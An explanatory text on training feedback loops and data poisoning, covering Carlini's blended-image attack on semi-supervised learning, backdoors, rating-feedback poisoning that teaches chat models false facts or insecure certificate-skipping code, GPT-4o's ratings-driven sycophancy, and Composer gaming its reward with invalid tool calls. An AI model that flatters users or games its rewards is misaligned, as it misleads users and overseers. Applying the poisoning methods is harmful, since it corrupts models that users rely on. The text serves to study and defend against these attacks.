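The third experiment tested text generation instead of classification. GPT-2 small, an early language model, wrote the second half of sentences, and its completions made up 80% of the new data. Taori and Hashimoto compared *nucleus sampling*, which picks each word at random from the more probable ones, with *beam search*, which looks for a continuation that is highly probable as a whole. After 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks per completion, a crude sign of repetitive text, had risen from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus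 sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The increase with beam search exceeded the theoretical limit, which can happen because the researchers estimated δ from the first model alone, and this gives only a minimum for the true value.

The loop also reduced one kind of harm, toxic text. A separate classifier rated 23% of the human-written text toxic but only 14.5% of the first models' completions. With sampling, the rate ended where it began, and with beam search it fell to 11.5%. The bias grew in that the output moved further from the human data, but few operators would object to less toxic text.

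To stabilise beam search, the researchers trained the model for five times as long, so that it would fit its training data closely and behave more like a sampler. The final count of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8. But the model became far worse at predicting new text (its perplexity, where lower is better, rose from 32 to 599), and a quarter of the five-token sequences in its output were copies from the training data. The result confirms the theory, but these side effects make the method impractical as a remedy.

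### What 200 more human labels are worth

Suppose each round adds m = 200 human-labelled and k = 800 self-labelled examples, and training shifts the bias by up to δ = 2 points. The bias can then reach at most δ(m + k)/m = 2 × 5 = 10 points.

The operator can double the human labels in two ways. One is to collect 200 extra examples and have people label them, which makes the factor 1,200/400 = 3 and the limit 6 points. The other is to have people label 200 of the 800 examples that the model would otherwise have labelled, which makes the factor 1,000/400 = 2.5 and the limit 5 points. The second method takes the same amount of human work and does slightly better, because it also removes 200 of the model's own labels.

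The table gives the largest possible bias after a given number of rounds, calculated from the time-dependent version of the bound with 10,000 human-labelled examples at the start. The fourth column is for an operator who trains each model on the newest batch alone. It uses the same δ for comparison, although such a small training set would probably make δ larger.

| New examples per round | 10 rounds, old data kept | 90 rounds, old data kept | 10 rounds, newest batch only | Limit |
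|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 human, 800 self-labelled | 3.0 points | 4.9 points | 9.1 points | 10 points |
| 400 human, 800 self-labelled | 2.9 points | 4.2 points | 5.9 points | 6 points |
| 400 human, 600 self-labelled | 2.7 points | 3.8 points | 5.0 points | 5 points |

The extra labels halve the limit at best. An operator who keeps old data may not notice much benefit for years, because the original 10,000 human labels keep the bias low and the loop takes a very long time to outweigh them. An operator who discards old data no longer has those original labels, so needs the extra ones more, and gets nearly their full benefit within ten rounds.

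The bound assumes that the m examples people label are a random draw from the normal stream of inputs. Reviewers often see only the pictures on which the model scored near its threshold, so their labels give little information about the cases it gets confidently wrong. A reviewer who approves a suggested tag without much thought in effect adds to k, however the label is recorded.

### When the inputs react

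All these results are based on the assumption that the model does not affect its inputs. The tagging model changes the labels on photographs, but not which photographs people take. Taori and Hashimoto consider this assumption natural for image tagging, and it allowed them to run controlled experiments, but it is plainly false for a lender or a spam filter.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a synthesis of research on predictions that affect what they predict, describes a "sampling feedback loop" in which a group's share of the data changes from one round to the next. In the extreme case, the group disappears from the training data. Suppose that in every round a tenth of the remaining doctors stop posting their photographs because they are tired of being mislabeled as nurses. After five rounds, doctors appear in 23% of the pictures instead of 33%, and people who label the pictures correctly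 will report that 77% show nurses.

The human labels then pull the model towards a population it has already changed, rather than back towards the original one. Doubling the number of human labels only makes the next model fit the changed population more closely. Amplification measured against current human labels could even be zero, so to notice the problem, the operator would have to compare today's inputs with those from before the model's release.

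An attacker's inputs break the assumption completely, because the attacker chooses them for their effect on the model.

### A wrong label carried from picture to picture

In *semi-supervised learning*, the whole feedback loop happens within one training run. The engineers supply a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. During training, the model predicts labels for the unlabelled examples and learns from those predictions. In UDA, one such method, a prediction counts as a label once the model's confidence reaches 95%. The most accurate methods of 2020 nearly matched the accuracy of ordinary training with a hundredth of the labels.

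Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, showed that an attacker can exploit this by supplying pictures with no labels at all. In the marketplace, the attacker might want a particular photograph of a knife to pass as a spoon. Adding the knife photograph to the unlabelled data achieves nothing, since the model will probably guess correctly that it shows a knife. So the attacker finds a photograph of a spoon that the engineers have labelled, and adds a series of blends between the two:

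blend = (1 − α) × spoon + α × knife

with α running from 0 to 1. Early in training, the model learns the correct label for the spoon. The first blend looks almost identical, and small changes to a picture rarely change a neural network's answer. Training reinforces this tendency by showing the model shifted or noisy copies of each picture under the same label. The model therefore labels the first blend "spoon", with growing confidence, and begins to learn from that guess. That makes "spoon" the natural guess for the next blend, and so on until the label reaches the knife. In one run that Carlini tracked, the starting picture had its label after ten passes through the data and the target had acquired the wrong one by the eightieth.

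Each label the classifier guesses is reasonable given the one before it, and the attacker never has to alter a label or get one past a reviewer. But if the blended examples near the target are too sparse, the label can spread nine tenths of the way to the target without reaching it.

Carlini tested three leading methods on three image collections. When blends made up 0.1% of the unlabelled data, or about 50 pictures in a collection of 50,000, the attack succeeded in 67% of attempts. At 0.5% it succeeded in 91%. Comparable attacks on fully labelled data had needed about 1%. Carlini made only eight attempts for each combination, because a single training run could take 20 hours on a graphics processor or, for one collection, more than five days. In a broader test of 1,600 shortened runs, the attack succeeded 51% of the time, and the rate ranged from 25% when the attacker wanted the label "horse"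 to 85% for "bird" or "cat". Carlini found no explanation for why some pictures were much easier to attack than others.

The basic attack assumes that the attacker knows at least one labelled training picture. Without that knowledge, and with 1% of the data, the attacker got the intended label in about half of the attempts, though the target always got a wrong label. Blended pictures look odd, so a person skimming the data might remove them. To avoid this, Carlini used an image generator to produce more natural intermediate pictures, and succeeded in nine of ten attempts, again with 1% of the data.

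Another variant resembles the retraining of a deployed model. Carlini trained a model on half of the unlabelled data, gave the attacker a copy, and then continued training on the other half, of which the attacker controlled 0.1%. The copy let the attacker start from a picture that was very close to the target and already received the desired label from the model. The chain from that picture to the target was shorter, the wrong label spread quickly, and eight of ten attempts succeeded.

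Adding human labels did not reliably prevent the attack. Increasing the number of labels from 40 to 4,000 on the 50,000-picture CIFAR-10 collection cut the success rate of the 0.1% attack from five in eight to one in eight for MixMatch, and from five in eight to two in eight for UDA. For FixMatch, the most accurate of the three methods, it stayed at seven in eight. These results are consistent with Taori and Hashimoto's bound, which limits the average shift over all inputs, because an attack on one photograph barely changes that average. The poisoned models also kept their normal test accuracy.

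Carlini also found that the more accurate training methods were easier to attack. He hypothesizes that they extract more from unlabelled data, including anything an attacker has added. If so, progress in training methods won't solve the problem.

His best defence tracks how predictions change during training. An ordinary unlabelled picture's label depends a little on many other pictures, whereas a blend's label depends almost entirely on its neighbours in the chain. The defence records the model's predictions on every unlabelled picture after each pass through the data, then checks whether a change in one picture's prediction is followed by a similar change in another's on the next pass. Poisoned pictures match their five nearest neighbours unusually closely. In tests, this separated them perfectly from clean pictures whenever the attack had worked. When the attack had failed, it also flagged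 0.1% of the clean pictures. The clean pictures that most resembled poisoned ones on this measure were near-duplicates, which can be removed without harm.

The operator has to train twice, once to find the poisoned pictures and once without them. Carlini expected later attacks to defeat the method. An attacker could, for instance, try to connect the chain to many ordinary pictures so that it would stand out less.

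### Newer loops, from live adaptation to majority votes

GPT-2 and these small image classifiers are long out of date, and their success rates don't transfer to current systems, but the underlying weakness has turned up in newer ones. Later attacks on semi-supervised learning went beyond single pictures to plant *backdoors*, patterns that trigger a chosen answer on any picture that carries them. The attacker puts the pattern on unlabelled pictures that belong to the chosen class. The model labels them correctly and learns to associate the pattern with the class. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports that a tiny share of such pictures can let an attacker control about 90% of the answers to pictures with the pattern.

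The defence blurs the training pictures to weaken the pattern, teaches the model early on which classes a picture does not belong to, and mixes unlabelled pictures with labelled ones from other classes. It cut the average attack success rate from 84.7% to 1.8%. The blur works because triggers that survive normal training tend to be fine, repetitive patterns over the whole picture, so an attacker who found a coarser one might escape it. Because the blur is a pre-processing step applied only in training, an operator who adopted it would have to check that it didn't make the model worse on sharp live pictures.

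In *test-time adaptation*, the loop runs during use, as the model adjusts itself to each batch of live, unlabelled inputs, often by making its own predictions more confident. This helps it cope with changes such as a new camera or bad weather. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) studies a shared service whose batches mix inputs from several users. An attacker submits altered pictures that change how the model handles other pictures in the same batch, so that those with a chosen trigger get a chosen label. The attack succeeded on about 90% of the pictures with the trigger. Earlier attacks made the model give the target label far too often, which an operator could notice. This one keeps the overall mix of labels close to normal, and an operator without the true labels has little else to monitor.

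The attacker in that study needs a copy of the original model, a place in the victim's batch and some way to get the trigger into the victim's picture, such as a sticker on an object. These conditions are hard to meet, and an operator could keep attackers out of the victim's batch by adapting the model to each customer's inputs separately.

Automatic labelling by other software carries related risks. Many malware classifiers learn from antivirus verdicts collected through services such as VirusTotal. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that corrupts these labels using only submitted files. Antivirus programs often depend on short, specific byte patterns, while a classifier uses many properties of the whole file. A small edit can therefore reverse the antivirus verdict but leave the file looking almost the same to the classifier, which then learns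 the wrong label for the original file too. The attack can make malware look harmless or legitimate software look malicious, as the doctored printer file did in 2013.

The researchers labelled files with 13 antivirus engines and trained eight classifiers on those labels. When poisoned files made up 0.06% of the training data per target, the classifiers misjudged 92% of the target files on average, and the strongest of six defences only reduced this to 82%. Accuracy on other files barely changed. The 13 engines stood in for VirusTotal, and the researchers did not poison any company's actual product. When they submitted edited files to VirusTotal, harmless files crossed the usual thresholds for "malicious". The edits also substantially lowered the number of detections for malware, which the researchers treat as a potential, unconfirmed risk.

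Such mistakes accumulate only if the program that supplies the labels also trains on them, or on the outputs of classifiers trained on them. If, by contrast, a fixed program with a 6% error rate labels 80% of every batch and people with a 2% error rate label the rest, 5.2% of the labels are wrong in every round. This distinction will matter more as language models replace human labellers. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a critique of research methods in language-model security, already calls this practice widespread.

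Some language models are now trained on their own answers. In *test-time reinforcement learning*, a model answers an unlabelled question many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and training rewards the attempts that agree with it. This can reinforce errors, as with the tagging model that always outputs "nurse". If 40% of the attempts at a maths problem reach the right answer, 45% reach the same wrong one and the rest scatter, the wrong answer becomes the label. Training then makes that answer more frequent, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loop and finds that false majorities become much more common as questions get harder. Close votes are also unreliable. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that for some questions the winning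 answer may change if the model tries again.

Someone who can add questions to the stream can influence what the model reinforces, but not always in the direction they want. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixed maths problems with jailbreak prompts, requests written to get around a model's safety training. A small Qwen model became less likely to comply with these prompts. It already refused most of the time, so most votes went to refusal. By the same logic, a model that usually complied would comply more often, much as imSitu's male and female biases each grew stronger.

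The tool-verification paper proposes giving more weight in the vote to answers that an outside tool has checked. Like a human label, such a check adds evidence from outside the model, and it costs far less. But it works only for questions whose answers a program can verify, such as calculations. No program can establish from an ambiguous photograph whether the woman in it is a doctor.

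## Chat models updated from users' ratings

Many chat services collect outside evidence about their models' answers through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each answer. Operators can use these clicks, called *preference feedback*, to train the next version. OpenAI's April 2025 statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* confirms that such ratings help shape the models in ChatGPT. Users can rate answers to any question, including ones no program could check, but the operator usually can't tell whether a rating is informed, careless or dishonest.

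*LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, lists "feedback poisoning", in which an adversary manipulates the ratings that an operator uses for retraining. False "not spam" reports poison a mail filter in the same way, but a spammer also writes the messages he reports. A chat user writes only the prompt, not the answer he rates, which looks like a serious obstacle for an attacker.

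### How a rating changes the model

In the original method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), engineers train a separate *reward model* to predict which answers people prefer. They then adjust the chat model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the chat model close to a *reference model*, normally the version before the update, because otherwise the chat model could learn to produce strange text that happens to score well.

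Two newer methods do without the separate reward model. Both compare the model in training with the reference model through the quantity

r(x, y) = log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the reference model. If training has not changed the probability of an answer, r is zero. If the answer has become more likely, r is positive.

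*Kahneman-Tversky Optimization* (KTO) learns from single ratings. Let f be +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. In the form given by Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, training minimises

L_KTO = E[ 1 − σ( fβ( r(x, y) − z₀(x) ) ) ]

Here E is the average over the rated examples, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The term z₀(x) measures how far the model's answers to this prompt have moved overall from the reference. The loss falls when an answer rated thumbs-up becomes more likely or one rated thumbs-down becomes less likely.

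The constant β determines how soon the effect levels off. With β = 0.1, the value used in the experiments below, and ignoring z₀, doubling an answer's probability reduces the loss for a thumbs-up only from 0.50 to 0.48. Most of the possible reduction remains, so further examples can keep pushing the model in the same direction.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred one y_w and a rejected one y_l. It minimises

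L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ) ]

The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. A lone thumbs-up doesn't supply a pair, so a service that uses DPO has to show two answers side by side, or match a liked answer with a disliked one. (People who choose among several generated images provide similar comparisons, as the next section describes.)

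Neither formula has a term for whether the answer is true or who rated it, so any protection against false ratings has to come from how the data is chosen or from other parts of training.

### An attacker who controls only the prompt and the rating

Earlier attacks on preference data mostly assumed that the attacker could write both the answers and the ratings. Hillel and her co-authors asked how much an ordinary user could do. Such a user can only rate what the model writes, but can ask it to write a false statement. In their attack, the user prompts the model to choose at random between a false sentence and a harmless one, then gives a thumbs-up if it produces the false one and a thumbs-down if it produces the harmless one.

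A prompt works best if it makes the two answers about equally likely. To see why, suppose the model can give only these two answers, and gives the false one with probability p = σ(s), where s is a number that training can shift. A thumbs-up on the false answer pushes log p upwards, and the slope of log p with respect to s is 1 − p. Because the false answer appears in a fraction p of attempts, the average push per attempt is

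p(1 − p)

which is 0.25 when p is one half, 0.09 when p is 10% or 90%, and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. If the model hardly ever gives the false answer, the attacker rarely gets a chance to reward it. If the model almost always gives it, a thumbs-up has little left to teach. Rating the true answer down contributes the same average amount again, so it doubles the push without moving the best value of p.

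A very patient attacker could still use a less balanced prompt. At p = 1%, each thumbs-up has about twice the effect it has at 50%, but the attacker needs fifty times as many attempts for each one.

Hillel and colleagues similarly argue that the false answer should be possible but not certain. They also claim that their prompts maximise the effect because r starts near zero. That can't set these prompts apart, since the model is normally identical to the reference model at the start of an update, which makes r zero for every prompt.

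Models follow the instruction reasonably well. GPT-5 gave the false sentence in 43% of attempts and the much smaller Qwen 2.5-7B in 47%. Zephyr-7B-beta, the open model used for the main results, gave it in 68%, sometimes with other text around it.

However, the attacker wants to change answers to ordinary questions, which contain no instruction to choose at random. The researchers therefore tested a second version of the prompt that ends with the ordinary question, in the hope that training would associate the rewarded sentence with the question as well as with the instruction before it.

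### Strong results in forced choices, weak ones in open answers

For the main experiments, the researchers trained Zephyr on 2,000 rated examples, of which 200 were poisoned and 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, to represent honest users' ratings. The researchers then tested the model without the attacker's instruction. In the forced-choice test, the model had to pick between a false answer and a sound one. In the open test, it answered freely, and another language model, GPT-4o, judged the answer.

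| What the attacker tried to teach | Method | False or insecure option in forced choice | In open answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | KTO | 51%, or 65% with the question added (5% before) | Model kept to its earlier answers |
| False financial news | KTO | 80.7% (34% before) | Model kept to its earlier answers |
| Insecure code | KTO | 53% | 60% |
| An invented animal | DPO | 11% | 5% |

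In the forced-choice tests, a model that picked at random would choose the false option half the time, so 51% means that the attack removed a correct preference without creating a false one. Only the version with the question added produced a clear preference for the invented animal. The financial result is higher, but the model already chose the false headline a third of the time before the attack. The appendix also indicates that the invented facts for training and testing came from one shared file, so the model may partly have recognised sentences it had seen in training.

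The attack on facts mostly failed when the model answered open questions, which users of a chat service ask far more often than they choose between two prepared sentences. The researchers tried datasets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples with 10%, 30% or 40% poisoned. Even 2,000 poisoned examples, 40% of the largest dataset, weren't enough to make false claims appear in open answers. The claims appeared only in a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, in 16% of those answers.

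The paper suggests that a large enough volume would close this gap, but another of its experiments points to a different obstacle. When the researchers paired the false answers directly with the plain question in the data, which no ordinary user could do, only 200 examples made the model repeat the invented facts in 93% of open answers. So preference training can teach a model of this size a false fact quite easily, but what the model learns under an instruction to choose at random carries over poorly. Adding more examples of that kind may be an inefficient way to make up for this.

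Insecure code was the exception. The attacker taught the model to write code that skips the check on a web server's identity certificate, which lets someone who intercepts the traffic read or alter it. The flaw appeared in 60% of open answers, even though the forced-choice figure was only 53%. Hillel and colleagues propose that it is easier to strengthen something the model already knows how to write than to make it contradict what it knows. The result covers only one flaw in one programming library, but it is the most worrying in the paper because the code still runs and a user may never look at that setting.

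The DPO results are small next to KTO's 51% and 65% on the same task, so the paper's claim that they are comparable is hard to accept. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the 11% for DPO is the final rate or the increase. The experiment suggests that the effect isn't unique to KTO, but an operator's choice of method could matter a great deal.

The attack barely changed scores on a short test of academic knowledge, so an operator who tested only for general quality would have noticed nothing wrong. Carlini's poisoned image classifiers similarly kept their normal accuracy.

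These experiments simulate a service's logs. A script assembled the poisoned examples and their ratings, and the researchers separately measured whether models would produce the false sentences. They used GPT-5 only for that measurement and attacked no commercial system. They informed major providers but could not test those providers' filters or other training signals. Each experiment also covers a single update, so the results don't show what happens when a slightly poisoned model answers other users, some of whom may give the false answer a good rating.

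### Does the number or the share of poisoned examples matter?

Two hundred ratings are a tenth of the experimental dataset but would be a tiny part of what a large service collects. The danger therefore depends on whether an attacker needs a certain *number* of poisoned examples or a certain *share*. Hillel and her colleagues argue that the number matters. When they mixed 100 poisoned examples about financial news with 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 80.7% in the run that had twice as many poisoned examples and about ten times the share.

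They cite much larger experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions, trained 72 language models from scratch, each with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They added poisoned documents to the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred poisoned documents did not produce this behavior, but 250 did at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

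Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, a later stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how often the attack succeeded.

The number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share partly because engineers usually train models in small batches. The model adjusts after each batch, which was 32 examples in the fine-tuning experiments and effectively 33 in those of Hillel and colleagues. With a batch of 33, 2,000 examples give about 61 steps and 10,100 give about 306. The extra clean examples mostly add steps, without reducing how much each poisoned example changes the model. If the operator instead averaged all the ratings into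 one large step, each poisoned rating would count in proportion to its share. This is only a rough account, because modern training methods also rescale their steps.

It also depends on what the clean data contains. No clean document includes the attacker's secret trigger, so nothing in the clean text contradicts what the model learns about it. The UltraFeedback examples have little to do with invented animals or a particular false headline, which Hillel and colleagues suggest is why the clean ratings fail to cancel the attack. On a live service, thousands of people might ask about a stock market fall that never happened, and some would rate a false answer down. The attacker would then have to outweigh the honest ratings on that subject. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes likewise had most effect on rare words.

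So obscure subjects such as small companies, little-known people and rarely used programming functions are probably the most exposed. For popular subjects, the share within the subject should matter more, though neither paper tested this. However, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites earlier theoretical work showing that an attacker who adds examples to a preference dataset may need many of them to mislead the model.

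Souly and colleagues did not study ratings or test whether their backdoors would survive realistic safety training later. In smaller experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. An operator who updates a chat model every few weeks does plenty of further training, but some of the training data may be answers that the poisoned model wrote.

### Too much agreement without an attacker

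Ratings can push a model in a bad direction even when everyone who gives them is sincere. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably *sycophantic*. The model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

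OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several reward signals in training, including whether answers are correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

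A modest change in the weight given to users' ratings could produce an abrupt change in behaviour. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. With these scores fixed, the order changes when the ratings' weight passes one third.

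It is uncertain how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and said that each of several changes, including those involving memory and fresher data, may have contributed. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. It did not publish a comparison with a model trained without the new ratings signal.

The tests' failure is easier to explain. Before the full release, OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users in an *A/B test*, which compares two versions on live traffic. The measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If people tend to reward agreement, a model that has learned to agree will also do well in a test based on their reactions. Expert testers had reported that the model felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific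 test for sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to the good figures.

The bias came from users in general, not from a few accounts with an unusual number of votes, so limiting how much each account could contribute, a sensible precaution against an attacker, would not have helped. A larger sample would not have corrected the bias either, because more ratings only measure the same short-term taste more precisely. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good.

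### Coding models retrained within hours

OpenAI took days to notice and reverse its update. Cursor, whose software helps programmers write code, has a faster feedback loop. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how Cursor trains Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, on whether users accept its suggestions. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Deploying a new version and collecting the data for the next training step took one and a half to two hours. According to the post, most other providers use fixed datasets or paid raters, and release models every few months.

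In the post's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making suggestions only when it expects users to accept more than a quarter of them. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted 28% more of those it did make. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28) gives about 1.01, so users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before. Nearly all the benefit came from leaving out unwanted ones.

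In March 2026 the company described a similar loop for Composer, a model for longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they could release an improved version as often as every five hours. The system turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it for serious regressions, and deploys it. In A/B tests, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

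Quick updates matter because the training method works best on data from the version it is adjusting, and reactions collected before an update are to an older version. Using real sessions also avoids having to simulate users, which the team considers much harder than simulating a computer. In this respect a feedback loop can reduce training-serving skew, because the model trains under the conditions in which it will be used.

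But it also creates new ways to go wrong. Composer often has to call tools, for instance to read a file. The engineers originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those examples never reached the training data and it received no penalty for them. This is a direct feedback loop of the kind Sculley and colleagues described. The engineers fixed it by counting invalid calls as failures.

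In another case, Composer learned to output clarifying questions instead of risky edits, because the reward penalized bad code but not unwritten code. Without a correction, the rate of editing would have dropped sharply. The engineers noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson, Trapani and their co-authors argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed in real use than in a simulation, because people who need working code will complain. That is plausible for a failed edit, but less so for flattery, which many users like, or for the disabled certificate check in the *LLM Hypnosis* experiments, which causes no visible failure. They limit their argument to rewards that truly capture what users want, and the rewards in those last two cases don't.

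Neither Cursor account discusses malicious users. Each Composer update draws on billions of tokens and uses large batches, so a few hundred dishonest reactions might have much less effect than in the Zephyr experiments. But a persistent attacker could try again in every update cycle and would learn within hours whether the attack was working. The short cycle also lets the operator withdraw a bad version quickly, if some test reveals it.

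### Learning from what users write next

Many users never click a rating but do reply to a bad answer. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use these replies for training. After a user's follow-up message o, they show the model the original prompt together with that message and calculate how likely each token of its earlier answer would now be. The training signal for token i is

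A_i = log( π(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(y_i | x, earlier tokens) )

If a user complains that an answer should have been just "yes" or "no", the unnecessary words become less likely in hindsight, so A_i is negative for them and training discourages them. The researchers trained on 14,000 real conversations. Qwen3-8B improved on every benchmark they reported. On a test of how often a judge prefers its answers to another model's, it rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on that test but became slightly worse at hard maths and coding problems.

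This signal could be more useful to an attacker than a rating button, because a rating only makes an existing answer more or less likely, whereas a reply can state what the answer should have been. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that irrelevant replies have little influence, but a false correction is still relevant, and the training procedure does not check whether corrections are true. They did not test the procedure against an attacker.

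### Screening prompts, trimming pairs and choosing what to rate

The prompts in *LLM Hypnosis* contain the sentence that the attacker later rates up, so an operator could exclude rated answers that mostly repeat text from the prompt. This filter would also remove many honest ratings of translations and edited letters, and an attacker could try to obtain the false sentence less directly. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026), which studies the related problem of models that update themselves during ordinary chats, gives some support for checking prompts first. It found that input screening flagged every attack, while a detector based on perplexity missed all the successful ones on Qwen3-8B.

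Another approach accepts that some ratings are false and tries to limit their influence. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, consider an attacker who swaps the preferred and rejected answers in up to K pairs. Their analysis uses a simple model that scores answers by a weighted sum of numerical features. Let v be the difference between the features of the two answers in a pair, and let z be the quantity inside σ in the DPO formula. The pair's contribution to the training gradient is β(σ(z) − 1)v. If somebody swaps the answers, it becomes βσ(z)v, and the difference between the two is

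βv

which does not depend on the state of the model. The defender can therefore calculate in advance how much harm a swap could do in each pair, without knowing which pairs the attacker changed. One defence removes the K pairs with the largest possible effect, and a gentler one gives them less weight.

The researchers tested this on 160,000 pairs, 30% of them swapped. When the attacker chose the most influential pairs, removal cut the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018, where zero means the same answer probabilities as a cleanly trained model. The gain was much smaller against an attacker aiming at a particular outcome. Removal combined with a penalty for moving far from the reference gave 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone.

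Swapping 30% of the pairs is a severe test, as the paper acknowledges, and it favours the defence. When fewer pairs are swapped, losing honest data and applying the penalty can do more harm than the attack would have done. The attack with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones would probably fall in that range, though it used single ratings, to which this method doesn't directly apply. *TPO* (2026) likewise tested another robust version of DPO with 10% to 40% of the pairs swapped. Defences of this type suit an operator who expects a large part of the ratings to be bad, but they may do more harm than good against a few hundred bad ratings on an obscure subject.

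A small set of trustworthy ratings might be more useful. *CleanRM* (2026) trains a reward model on noisy feedback using a few clean examples. In sample conversations, chat models trained with this reward model refused harmful requests that models trained with ordinary reward models did not. These conversations illustrate the method but don't measure how well it works against someone who gives false ratings on purpose.

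An operator could also adopt a rule from Hotmail's polling of volunteers and train only on ratings it requested for randomly chosen answers. If it chose 1% of answers, an attacker who prepared 200 special prompts would get about two of them into the retraining set. Getting 200 in would take about 20,000 prompts, and that many near-identical requests to choose between the same two sentences should be easy to notice. The operator could no longer train on most unprompted complaints, but it could still read them, and they are often the quickest sign that an update has gone wrong.

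## Generative models retrained on outputs that people selected

An operator collects ratings and replies through its own service, but a model's outputs can also come back through the public web, where people publish them without saying how they made them. Machine translation had this problem long before chat models. Engineers gathered training data from web pages that existed in two languages, and translation systems had produced many of those pages.

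### Did Google Translate learn from itself?

McGraw and colleagues tell the story twice in their 2020 risk analysis. In their list of risks, they call it a rumour about the service's early days. One page later, among the countermeasures, they say it "once happened". They cite no source in either place.

Better evidence comes from *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction* (Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues, 2011). The researchers searched the web for pairs of documents that appeared to be translations of each other, the method Google's researchers used to collect training data. They then checked each page's source code for plug-ins that automatically translate a site and publish the result. Among pages paired with English ones, the share of content produced by these plug-ins was highest for Tagalog (50.6%), Hindi (44.5%) and Galician (41.9%).

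Google's data collection picked up machine translations on a large scale. The figures don't show how many of these came from Google's own system, and they leave out text that people pasted in by hand from a translation service. The paper calls the data "potentially self-generated" and warns that training on it would reinforce the errors of earlier versions. Google Translate probably learned from some of its own output, but the paper does not report that the public service got worse, so that part of the rumour remains unsupported.

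### A watermark made of word choices

Venugopal and his co-authors wanted to recognise their system's translations on the web and leave them out of training. Their method hides a statistical pattern, or *watermark*, in the choice between translations of similar quality.

In the experiments, the system produced 100 candidate translations of each sentence. A secret *hash function* turns each candidate into a string of 0s and 1s that looks random but is always the same for the same text. For ordinary text, about half the digits are 1s, and the system favours candidates with a higher share. Readers can't notice this preference because they don't have the function.

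To test a page later, the engineers apply the function to its text and count the 1s. If the page yields n digits of which x are 1s, the probability that unmarked text would yield at least x of them is

P(X ≥ x) = Σ C(n, i) / 2ⁿ, summed over i from x to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i digits out of n. If this probability is below 5%, the engineers treat the page as their own system's work. The test needs a fair amount of text. With 55 ones among 100 digits, the probability is 18% and the page passes as human. With 550 among 1,000, the same proportion, it is less than 0.1%.

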